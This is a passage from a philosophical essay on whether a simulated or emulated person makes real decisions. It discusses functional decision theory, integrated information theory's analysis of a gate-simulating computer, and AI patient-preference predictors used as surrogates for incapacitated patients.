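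MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory's advice would have to change abruptly. Suppose a physical process makes people leave the open box and, by a separate path, puts money in the closed one. Suppose the second path is then routed through an onlooker who inspects the process and fills the box accordingly, and the onlooker gradually becomes more sophisticated. At some point, a tiny change will switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Evidential decision theory's advice also switches suddenly, at an accuracy of 50.05%, so a sudden switch isn't strange in itself. But accuracy changes smoothly, and we can calculate the threshold. Functional decision theory needs a comparable measure of how closely the predictor's process resembles Ana's, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the handling of computations whose correlation is uncertain as an unfinished part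 of the theory.

### Computations that differ slightly

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same computation. Suppose a foreign calculator is exactly like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. Whether it gives different answers or the same answers in a different notation depends on what the sign means in that country, just as whether the device computes "and" or "or" depends on what 5 volts means. MacAskill concludes that whether the predictor ran Ana's computation depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

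As with the A-B-D circuit, relabelling doesn't change the causal organisation. The predictor's machinery narrows the choice of interpretation further, because one of the model's two outputs leads the predictor to fill the box and the other doesn't, whatever we call them. Demski adds that physical agents raise similar problems for other decision theories, and that functional decision theory is at least an attempt to address them.

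Slight differences are harder to deal with. Drescher notes that two implementations could use different materials and even different algorithms, and could disagree about some inputs while agreeing about the one that matters, which leaves "quite a bit of latitude" over what to count as equivalent. Suppose Ana's model is a little more suspicious of strangers than she is. Both leave the open box when it holds $1,000, but as the sum rises, the model starts taking both boxes at $200,000 and Ana at $300,000, so their choices differ only between those amounts. For the $1,000 problem, the difference hardly seems to matter. But with $250,000 in the open box, Ana has little reason to think that leaving it makes a full closed box likely, even if the model runs nearly the same computation as she does. How much weight she should give the model's choice therefore depends on the offer, and a single verdict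 of "same" or "different" would leave this out.

### The choice and the kind of chooser

The theories are most controversial where Ana can already see what the predictor has done. In a case from MacAskill, she must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated her long ago and put the bomb on the left because the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because if her function output "left", the simulation would have chosen left too and there would be no bomb.

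Demski defends this advice by considering everyone the predictor might face. People who would take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb in it, and they save $100. Another reader points out that the case doesn't specify whether the simulation saw a bomb. These replies make the advice easier to understand, but they don't help Ana, who can see that the simulation chose the right-hand box. If she takes the left one, she will burn, and she will have chosen differently from the simulation.

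MacAskill suggests separating the question of what to do from the question of what sort of person to be. It may be best to be someone who leaves the $1,000, yet still right to take it once the predictor has finished. Yudkowsky points out that both sides agree that Ana should bind herself to leaving the open box, if she can, before the predictor examines her. Even a causal decision theorist would advise this, because it would cause the predictor to fill the closed box.

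Later work has not ended the dispute. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tested the theory against causal and evidential decision theory in a simulated population, and reported that it also performs well on classical problems in game theory. Such results can show which agents do well in a given environment. Schwarz had already granted that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory, but denied that this makes each of their choices rational. He also noted that agents who care about one another can get many of the same benefits while reasoning causally.

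*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in June 2026, argues among other things that followers of functional decision theory would do badly if a government tortured them for their views. One reader replied that anyone can invent a world that punishes any theory, and that functional decision theory is meant to win only on "fair" problems. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, published the following month, calls the debate an impasse and proposes reading theories of this kind as being about commitment.

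Neither side has to hold that Ana and the model make a single decision. Disturbing her brain tonight wouldn't change the model's choice this morning, so there are two decision tokens. But when Ana deliberates, she is finding out which of her reasons win, not disturbing her brain. If the model weighed the same reasons in the same way, she is also learning which of them won this morning. Her choice can therefore be evidence of the model's choice without causing it. The two sides still dispute whether she should also choose as though she controlled the model's choice.

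Sharing a decision type also doesn't require being the same person. Drescher imagines playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with Yudkowsky. Each player scores more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both score less if both betray than if both cooperate. Since each knows that the other reasons as he does, Drescher expects both to cooperate. Their goals differ, since each wants points for himself, so they share a computation only at a level of abstraction that leaves out who they are.

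Suppose Ana's new employer pays moving costs in advance, but only to candidates whose brain models stay in the job when run through the next two years. The employer pays her, and after one year she wants to leave. Functional decision theory may give her a reason to stay, since the employer wouldn't have paid if it had predicted that she would leave. But although her model decided to stay for both simulated years, Ana hasn't promised to stay and still has to decide whether to work a second year.

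## A computer that simulates four logic gates

Ana's model could have decided to stay in the job only if computers can make decisions. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) deny that ordinary computers can, and they worked out their reasons using a system small enough to analyse completely. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared four connected logic gates with a simple computer that simulates them. They concluded that a computer could do everything a person does, possibly even by simulating her neurons, without having her experiences. Tononi and colleagues also argue that such a computer would make no decisions.

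### The gates and the computer

The four gates are called P, Q, R and S. Each is on or off, so together they have 16 possible states, and each state determines the next.

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer with 117 units, arranged much as in an ordinary computer. Four data registers hold the simulated values P′, Q′, R′ and S′. Other registers hold the program, which is the four gates' transition table. A selector circuit called a multiplexer uses the present state to select the next state from the table, and buffer units store the result until a clock lets it into the data registers. The computer needs eight updates to simulate each step of the four gates.

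This makes the computer a short lookup table with its present state fed back in, the same kind of table that passed both tests on the A-B-D circuit. If an experimenter sets Q′ to 1 at the start of a cycle, the computer goes through the same states as the gates would if Q were set to 1. The experimenter could still tell the two systems apart by cutting wires. They could cut the wire between two of the original gates and leave the other wires intact, but no single wire in the computer corresponds to that one, because every simulated influence runs through the same selector.

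### How IIT assesses a system

IIT starts from experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list five properties that they think every experience must have: it exists for whoever has it, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite borders, and it has structure. They then look for physical systems whose causal power has the same properties. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

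1. **State transitions.** Set the system to each possible state and record what follows. The computer has 2 to the power 117 states, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵, so researchers work from its wiring and update rules instead.
2. **The power of the whole over itself.** Choose a group of units and hold everything outside it fixed. Work out how far the group's present state narrows down its own previous and next states.
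3. **The cut.** Divide the group into parts, replace the signals that cross the division with random noise, and see how much of that narrowing disappears. The division that does the least damage determines the group's score, φ.
4. **The winner.** Compare all the possible groups. The one with the highest φ is called a complex, and no group that overlaps it counts as one.

Suppose two units, X and Y, each copy the other's last value, and X is on while Y is off. The next state is certain to be X off and Y on. If someone cuts the wire from X to Y and lets a fair coin set Y, the probability of that next state falls to ½. IIT measures the loss as

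*p* × log₂(*p* / *p*′),

where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities before and after the cut. Here it is 1 × log₂(1/½) = 1. The calculation for the previous state gives the same result, and no other cut does less damage, so φ is 1. If each unit copied only itself, cutting between them would change nothing and φ would be 0. They would be two systems that happen to sit side by side.

A second quantity, Φ, is the sum of the irreducible causal contributions of all the subsets within a complex and the overlaps between them. IIT identifies Φ with the amount of consciousness.

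| | Four gates | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| φ of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four gates | 24 small ones |
| Φ of each complex | High for its size | 6 or less |
| With a different system to simulate | – | Complexes stay simple and much the same |

For the last comparison, the team used a second group of four units, which follow a cellular automaton called Rule 110 and have a substantially different causal structure from P, Q, R and S. Tononi and colleagues write that the computer's complexes would be the same whatever it simulated, while Marshall and colleagues say only that they remain "qualitatively similar". Treating groups of the computer's gates as single larger units didn't reproduce the original's structure either. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the computer's bottlenecks, the few central components that all its signals must pass through.

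### From existing to deciding

Tononi and colleagues' case against the computer as a decider depends on four premises:

1. Only a complex exists for itself. A rock or a car exists only for someone who observes it. (This is a claim about what there is, which IIT bases on its account of experience.)
2. Only what exists for itself can cause anything, properly speaking. (This is a claim about causation.)
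3. Deciding means causing an action because of alternatives and reasons that are present in one's experience. (This is a claim about what a decision is.)
4. The computer as a whole is not a complex, and the small complexes inside it have nothing to do with what it simulates. (This is the result of the calculation.)

It follows that the computer decides nothing.

If IIT's measure is the right one, the fourth premise is the best supported of the premises for the 117-unit computer. Extending it to Ana's model takes a further argument, because the measure can't feasibly be calculated exactly for large systems. Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger computer of the same design would have the same bottlenecks, which is plausible but has not been measured.

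Tononi and colleagues say that a free choice requires someone to see more than one option, consider reasons, settle on an option and carry it out. A driver absorbed in music on an empty highway makes no choice until she wonders whether to turn off for a snack. A functionalist could accept this much of the third premise and deny only that the options and reasons must be conscious. The example of the parents who wake when their baby cries suggests that some decisions don't need conscious reasons, though Ana's decision might.

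Requiring consciousness could also exclude some of what Ana's own brain does from her decision. Tononi and colleagues expect the brain's main complex to lie mostly towards the back of the cortex, with some prefrontal regions outside it. If part of her comparison of pay with distance happens in those regions, that part would not belong to her decision, however much it affected the outcome.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. Tononi and colleagues accept that people can say a rolling rock caused a car to crash, but they call the rock an extrinsic cause, one that exists only relative to an observer. The computer could cause an email to reach Ana's employer in the same sense. That seems enough to make it a decider, provided its own process settled the matter. The remaining objection is that there was nobody in the machine for whom accepting the job was an option, which is a claim about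 experience.

Tononi and colleagues want a stronger sense of "cause" so that Ana herself can be the cause of what she does. If her neurons exist in their own right and each makes the next one fire, there seems to be nothing left for her decision to cause. According to IIT, the complex exists in its own right and the neurons within it don't, so Ana is the cause. Others reply that explanations in terms of reasons and neurons can both be true, just as we can explain a robot's behaviour by its program without denying that it has transistors. Tononi and colleagues think this gives us only a convenient way of talking about free will, but someone content with that doesn't need the second premise.

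The first premise has consequences that many people find hard to accept. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi accepts that a large square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* describes IIT as potentially very liberal about machines, since it implies that engineers could easily build systems with as much consciousness as they liked. But a grid of XOR gates might exist for itself and still have nothing to decide. So even if IIT is right about consciousness, a high Φ doesn't make a system a decider, and we still have to ask whether it weighs any options.

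### Chips wired like neurons

IIT's objection is to how a computer's parts are connected, not to their being made of silicon. Tononi and colleagues explicitly set aside fully neuromorphic computers, whose chips contain physical units connected somewhat as neurons are. Albantakis and Tononi (2021) say in *What we are is more than what we do* that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

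Engineers have built parts of such hardware. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a circuit from 1991 that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. A much larger system, SpiNNaker2, is designed to have up to 10 million hardware neurons, about the number of neurons in a zebrafish's brain. Marshall and colleagues propose to model a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a small system like P, Q, R and S. They say the computer might have almost no causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a structure that matches the simulated system's.

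Suppose engineers move Ana's model from an ordinary server to a neuromorphic chip on Wednesday night, and the chip has the structure IIT requires. According to IIT, Thursday's decision could then be real. But the model would have memories of thinking about the job from Monday to Wednesday, and on this view nobody did that thinking. Its decision might still depend heavily on conclusions it reached on the server.

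### The unfolding argument

Moving the model to a new chip need not change its outputs. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this kind of case in an objection to IIT known as the unfolding argument. IIT holds that a system without feedback, meaning loops through which its parts can influence themselves, has no consciousness. But for any system with feedback, there is one without it that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time. The two would give the same answers to every question about their experience. Since experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do, Doerig and colleagues concluded that no experiment could support IIT's claim that one is conscious and the other isn't.

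The A-B-D circuit shows how unfolding works. The circuit has feedback because D keeps itself on. An engineer can build ten copies of D, one for each step, with each taking its value from A, B and the copy before it. Signals then travel in only one direction, so no part affects itself, and φ is 0. But the device works for only ten steps, and each added step makes it larger.

Albantakis and Tononi accept, citing a 1965 theorem, that any computation can in principle run without feedback. They deny that this refutes IIT, because what a system does was never supposed to show whether it is conscious. Marshall and colleagues add that the theory can be tested in healthy adults, whose reports researchers have reason to trust, and then applied elsewhere. In one such test, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. This measure very reliably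 distinguishes awake people from those under anaesthesia.

That is good evidence that integration accompanies consciousness in human brains, but much weaker evidence about unfolded systems, because in a human brain the integration and the behaviour it supports occur together. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that many newer theories also claim to explain the result. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the argument is still debated.

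For decisions, unfolding gives a different result from a lookup table of whole histories. If an experimenter forces the first copy of D to 0, the second copy receives that 0 and stays off, as do all later copies. The unfolded circuit therefore passes the clamp test, although its φ is 0. Kanai and Ma's stricter test still distinguishes it from the original, because no single part plays D's role throughout. But the reason and the veto affect the outcome in the same way in both circuits. If the original circuit made a simple decision, it is hard to see why the unfolded one didn't, even if it could never make another.

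### Tononi's twin

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines Tononi undergoing gradual neuron replacement without knowing it, until a conventional computer does all his brain's work. This Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would, defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. He could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the view that simulated brains have no experience. Tononi has written that his own consciousness is the one thing he is certain of, so his twin would presumably choose the last option.

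Proponents of IIT must say that the twin is wrong about himself. Shanahan asks how the real Tononi could know any better. Tononi has never measured his brain's Φ, and Φ plays no part in causing him to say that he is conscious, since his twin says the same with hardly any Φ. Albantakis and Tononi's distinction between what a system does and what it is suggests the reply that Tononi knows he is conscious by having experiences, not from what he says. This reply is consistent, but it means that nothing he tells anyone else can support his claim to be conscious.

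Shanahan's point is more damaging when applied to decisions. Suppose Ana and her model on the server respond in the same way to every change in the offer. Her high Φ then makes no difference to which reply she sends, so it is odd to say that Φ enables her to cause it. Tononi and colleagues would answer that matching behaviour shows only that the model predicts her reply, as with the dominoes. But we settled the domino case by holding up a domino to see which chain it belonged to. Setting Q′ likewise changes what the computer does next, so by the same test the computer's parts do cause its output.

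Shanahan thinks measures of integration are scientifically useful, and that people will have to meet human-level AI before they can decide whether to treat it as conscious. He doesn't reject IIT outright or defend functionalism.

### Naming what is missing

According to Kanai and Ma, anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which causal structure it lacks. Proponents of IIT can do this unusually well, since they can point to the irreducible structure that the four gates have and the computer doesn't.

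Kanai and Ma therefore question how IIT divides up the computer. IIT's proponents start with the hardware gates, but a system's real units might be combinations of gates. IIT also holds that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, the one where φ is highest. Kanai and Ma leave open the possibility that a simulation could have experience at a coarser level, whatever is true of the transistors. They argue that IIT's conclusion about simulations depends on its rule, but don't claim to have refuted the rule.

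Proponents of IIT reply that researchers can't combine gates however they like. Marshall and colleagues require each larger unit to be irreducible itself, because otherwise they would be building a unified whole from parts that have no unity. The computer's registers and selector don't combine into units that meet this requirement.

The one-level rule doesn't suit decisions, whether or not it suits experience. A hiring committee can decide to offer Ana the job while each member decides how to vote. We don't usually think the committee's decision cancels the members' decisions, or the reverse.

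### Searle's storm

Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. The comparison suggests that simulating a brain may not be enough to produce a mind.

But simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a chess program makes real moves that its opponent has to answer. A simulated storm can't wet the street because the computer has no water, but a decision produces a choice between options instead of a substance. If the computer controls the outgoing mail, the employer receives a real acceptance, even though a simulation sent it. So the comparison with rain may count against simulated feeling, if feeling depends on a physical ingredient as rain does, but it gives little reason to doubt simulated deciding.

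Searle's main argument does bear on deciding. He held that a system could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any of them. Ana weighs the salary because she understands what it would pay for. If a state of her model stands for the salary only because the engineers labeled it that way, the model isn't weighing the salary. One reply is that the state also depends on the real salary, through the news the model receives, and affects how the model responds to that salary. Searle rejected such replies because signals from the outside world would reach the system only as more symbols. Kanai and Ma would again ask him what is missing, since Ana's neurons also receive only signals.

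### Living matter

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is associated with biological naturalism, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. According to Kanai and Ma, candidates for the crucial ingredient include metabolism, cell membranes, neurotransmitters and an organism's continual self-maintenance. They reply that if one of these is essential, a biological naturalist should explain what it does for consciousness and whether something else could do the same. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, a sceptic about whole brain emulation, also favours a biological theory of consciousness.

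These views are about feeling, and someone can hold them while accepting that a machine reasons and chooses. Extending them to decisions requires another premise, such as that a choice must matter to whoever makes it, and that things matter only to a living being that can do well or badly. Ana has to pay rent and her model doesn't, which might show that the model has no stake in the job. But a financial adviser with no stake in Ana's pension can still decide how to invest it.

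*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* piece by Seth, Block and Tononi under the title *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*. The title is about consciousness, and the three have not all defended the same theory of it. According to IIT, Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on neither computation nor anything distinctively biological, so Tononi and a strict biological naturalist should disagree about a suitable silicon brain. Their agreement about AI therefore doesn't commit the three to a shared reason for denying that Ana's model decides. Tononi's reason rests on the premise that only what exists for itself can be a cause.

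### Simulating and duplicating

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* explains more exactly what a simulation lacks. It treats a scientific model as a mathematical structure plus an interpretation that specifies what the variables measure and which physical processes change them. In a simple model of a forest fire, for example, each square of a grid holds 0 for bare ground, 1 for a tree or 2 for a burning tree. A tree next to a burning tree catches fire at the next step, and a burning tree becomes bare ground. With a different interpretation, the same grid could describe an infectious disease.

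A computer simulates the fire if its states correspond to those of the grid. A duplicate has to meet three conditions:

- its measurable properties correspond to the states of the model;
- they are the properties the model is about, such as whether a tree is alight;
- they change through the processes the model describes, such as the transfer of heat.

The paper uses a detailed brain model published by Izhikevich and Edelman in 2008 to develop this into six criteria for duplicating a brain, and finds that simulations often fail to meet them. It suggests that some neuromorphic computers could duplicate neural structures as simple models describe them. These computers use memristors, components whose conductivity changes with the current flowing through them, much as a synapse's strength changes with use.

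A duplicate needs only the causal powers that are relevant to the phenomenon in question. An artificial heart counts as a duplicate of a heart even though it isn't biologically a heart, so a duplicate of a decision might not need living cells. The powers it needs depend on the model of deciding. If the rising quantity in Platt and colleagues' account of the monkeys has to be the firing rate of physical neurons, Ana's model on a server only simulates her decision. If it is the strength of the case for accepting the job, the server may have that quantity too. A neuroscientist would normally mean the firing rate, but when Ana's sister asks how Ana decided, she is asking about the strength of the case.

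## A model that speaks for a patient who cannot choose

Ana can overrule her model as long as she can answer the employer herself, but hospitals often have to act for patients who can't answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Paramedics revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

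The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, the rule that a surrogate deciding for the patient should choose as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends it as a way of respecting the autonomy the patient used to have. The standard matters most when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh, for example, a longer life against a more comfortable one.

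### How often surrogates are right

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether her surrogate chose correctly, so they use invented scenarios. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the method. Patients say whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation if, for example, a stroke had left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Their surrogates separately predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 of these studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time.

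*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies on cognitive impairment, reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

A high percentage can also mean very little if nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* describes a study of 200 pairs. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The study therefore also used the kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance:

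κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Surrogates also predicted yes for 195 patients, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, the best result of the four scenarios.

### A predictor trained on one person's records

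In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use a patient's age, gender and other characteristics to predict what the patient would want. It would base the prediction on how people with similar characteristics answered a large survey about hypothetical medical situations. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would ignore the patient's own reasons.

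In 2024, Earp's team, which includes Rid and Wendler, proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. It would start from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next words. Engineers would fine-tune the model by continuing its training on text by or about the patient, such as health records, questionnaires, emails and blog posts. They could give medical documents more weight by repeating them more often in training. Surrogates and doctors could then ask what treatment the patient would choose, how strongly she would prefer it, and how much she would want her family involved. A P4 might predict that S would want artificial feeding even if most women like her wouldn't.

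Both predictors model behaviour, not neural activity. They use no measurements of the patient's brain, and none of their parts corresponds to a neuron or a brain region. The P4 is closer to the language model that learned from someone's diary than to an emulation, although Earp and colleagues call it "a kind of 'digital psychological twin'". It could give the patient's answer without reaching it the way she would.

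*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) sketched CareDecider, software that doctors could consult directly. It would use other patients' decisions and the patient's own answers to questions to estimate how much the patient values different outcomes. The paper acknowledged that CareDecider might misrepresent a patient's wishes or make decisions the patient had never considered.

Tests have only recently begun. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports on three models that predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models were up to 70.6% accurate, and all three did better than the people's partners. Comparing them with partners is more informative than comparing them with the 68% figure from the 2006 review, which covered different people and questions. The models used different machine-learning methods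 from those proposed for the P4.

In Cheng and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), the language model GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of the choices made by simulated cancer patients. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A surrogate needs to know what distinguishes one person from another. As Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, work of this kind has used patients with similar preferences, so it remains unclear whether the models can predict those differences.

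The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but does not give the number of participants or the rate of agreement expected by chance. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own proposal.

### Whose opinion the model gives

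A fine-tuned model retains most of what it learned from other people's writing. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) warn that it may give the view most common in its original training data, in words that sound like the patient's. Its answers may also depend on how someone phrases the question. They remark that nobody would rely on a human surrogate who was both for and against prolonging life, depending on the wording. (Starke and Jox later helped develop the resuscitation models.)

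Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this worry into a dilemma. If the patient's records show what she would want, people can read them directly and consider when she wrote them and whether she was joking, context that fine-tuning discards. If the records don't show this, the model relies on patterns from the general population, which might include a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. The P4 was supposed to replace this use of group statistics, but instead makes it harder to notice because the answer sounds personal. Marchegiani proposes a program that finds the patient's relevant statements and quotes them word for word for the family and doctors to interpret.

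Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and values well. Marchegiani replies that this model had the interview transcripts in its prompt, whereas a fine-tuned P4 would not.

The dilemma is strongest when the patient once said something definite about feeding tubes. Most people leave less direct evidence, such as how they spoke of a grandparent's last year or what they gave up to stay independent. Someone still has to judge how the patient would have weighed this evidence, and a model might sometimes do that better than a distressed relative. But someone would have to show that the patient's own evidence determines the model's answer. One way would be to reverse the values expressed in the training text while keeping its style. If the prediction stayed the same, it would not depend on the patient's values, even if it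 was worded in the patient's style.

### Adviser, proxy or the patient's own voice

The predictor's proponents mostly present it as a source of advice. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) call it a supplement to surrogates, doctors and advance planning, not an autonomous decision-maker. Even if the model is accurate, the surrogate can ask what evidence it used and whether the patient had changed her mind.

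Starke and Jox doubt that a predictor would remain an adviser. They argue that surrogates would find it very hard to disregard a predictor known to be more accurate than relatives, so the predictor would decide in practice. If a surrogate would have approved the opposite treatment just as readily on the model's advice, the model is making the decision, even if the hospital calls it an adviser. Families may welcome this, because responsibility for such a choice is distressing.

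Some designs more openly make the model a delegate. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called ACPAgent and asked 15 people in four workshops to train it as their personal proxy for future care. The team studied how much independence participants wanted the agent to have and how much control they wanted people to keep. The study helps show what people might authorise, but not whether the agent would choose correctly.

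The boldest view is that the model is the patient's own voice. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) consider when a replica might count as an extension of someone's personhood without being the same person. They describe a language model that researchers fine-tuned on Dennett's writings with his consent. Even experts struggled to tell its answers to philosophical questions from his, and non-philosophers did no better than chance. Dennett had suggested that such replicas were counterfeits. He and the researchers had agreed that nobody else would have access to the model and that it would not be kept after his death, and the researchers deleted it after he died.

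Dennett's consent made it legitimate to build the replica, but its terms didn't authorise the replica to speak for him afterwards, and sounding like him couldn't have given it that authority. A P4 that outputs "I want you to stop" in S's style may be especially misleading, because her family could mistake the words for a decision she had made.

### Annoni's objection and the reply

The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that even a perfectly accurate P4 would not respect a patient's autonomy. As Earp and colleagues present it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

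1. Suppose that doctors can respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by choosing whatever fits her values, without her consent.
2. They should then be able to respect a conscious patient's autonomy in the same way.
3. A doctor could therefore respect a conscious patient's autonomy by secretly giving them a placebo, if the patient would probably have preferred it.
4. But that would be deception, not respect, so the supposition is false.

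Annoni thinks respect for autonomy requires the patient's own explicit, specific consent. He allows that a P4 could help surrogates honour the patient's identity, which is a different value from autonomy.

Earp and colleagues reply that the placebo is wrong because it bypasses a choice the patient could have made. An unconscious patient has no present choice to bypass, so respecting her means following her written instructions or, if there are none, her known or inferred values. They add that Annoni's standard would count many accepted practices as violations, including emergency treatment of unconscious patients. They also deny that respecting autonomy is just satisfying preferences.

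The reply deals with the placebo, but it doesn't make the P4's answer the patient's decision. If the prediction is right, doctors who follow it do what she would have decided and may respect her by doing so, but she still hasn't decided anything. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, likewise hold that following a deliberate expression of a person's will respects their autonomy more than following even a very accurate prediction.

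Earp and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she is still capable. This could meet much of the objection, because approving the draft would be her own choice even though the draft itself would be only a prediction. It wouldn't help S, who can no longer approve anything.

Starke and Jox go further than Annoni, claiming that only another autonomous person can fully respect someone's autonomy. This would rule out the P4 as a surrogate however well it reasoned, but might still allow an emulation if the emulation were a person.

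### Twins of an unresponsive brain

Doctors increasingly use the term "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" for the vegetative state. Patients open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles, but their behaviour shows no sign of awareness. In *Can digital brain twins dissolve the uncertainties surrounding unresponsive wakefulness?*, Comerci and colleagues (2026) ask whether a computer model of such a patient's brain would help relatives decide about life support. They know of no such model for this condition, and no concrete proposal to build one.

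The proposed twin would represent the structure and activity of the physical brain, update as the patient's condition changed, and use data from similar patients to forecast recovery. It could help with diagnosis, which is often wrong; in one study of 40 patients, doctors had misdiagnosed 43%. Researchers could also try treatments on the twin before giving them to the patient. Comerci and colleagues stipulate that it would have no psychological traits, so nobody could use it to learn the patient's preferences or predict what she would say. The P4, by contrast, would imitate what she says without modelling her brain.

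They imagine a woman whose religion forbids withdrawing artificial feeding. Her digital twin predicts that she will never recover and shows that she is in constant pain. Her husband now knows more about her condition, but he still has to decide whether her faith should outweigh her suffering, which the twin's results can't settle. The case is slightly odd, because a patient who feels pain must be aware of something, and the diagnosis would therefore be wrong. It still shows that better medical facts can make a decision harder. Under substituted judgment, though, the husband's question would partly be about what his wife would have chosen. Believers would differ on whether constant pain justifies an exception, so a model of how she weighed such things would be useful to him.

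### If the model were an emulation of the patient

Suppose Ana has S's accident on Friday, and the laboratory still has the faithful emulation that has been running since Monday. It has her values and memories, and it can weigh whether the doctors should keep feeding her. They explain the situation, and it says they should stop.

If Ana's sister listens to the emulation and then decides for herself, the emulation is an adviser. It may be the best possible adviser, because it has made a decision of the type Ana would have made. But if the doctors have to follow its decision, it is no longer an adviser, and someone must explain why it has that authority.

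Authority over Ana's treatment could come from two sources. Ana had it because the life and body were hers. Her sister could have it because Ana appointed her or because the law gives it to relatives, whether or not she resembles Ana. The emulation could have the second kind of authority if Ana had appointed it. To have the first kind, it would have to be Ana, and running the same process doesn't establish that it is. Its claim is stronger now than when she was well, because no one else with her memories can object. But the body in the hospital bed isn't the emulation's, and the emulation wouldn't die if the feeding stopped.

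While Ana was well, researchers could check an emulation more directly than they can check a surrogate, by comparing its answers with hers. After the accident, no comparison would be conclusive. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may answer differently than she would have before, because illness can change people profoundly.

Under substituted judgment, the doctors follow the choice Ana would make if she knew the present facts, so they have to tell the emulation about the accident. They also have to decide whether to tell it what it is. If they let it believe it is the patient, it will answer the right question, but they will have deceived it. If they tell it the truth, it has to work out what it would want in Ana's place, as her sister does, though with far better knowledge of Ana. It might also be too shocked by the news to think as Ana would have. Like any copy,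 it may drift further from her the longer it runs.

The emulation starts from a healthy brain and doesn't receive signals from the injured body. Comerci and colleagues note that people without disabilities, including doctors and relatives, often underestimate how good life is for people with serious disabilities. The emulation might make the same mistake, and so might Ana on Monday. If she has some awareness and seems to want to live, an exact copy of her earlier self shouldn't automatically overrule her. Earp and colleagues also say that a patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

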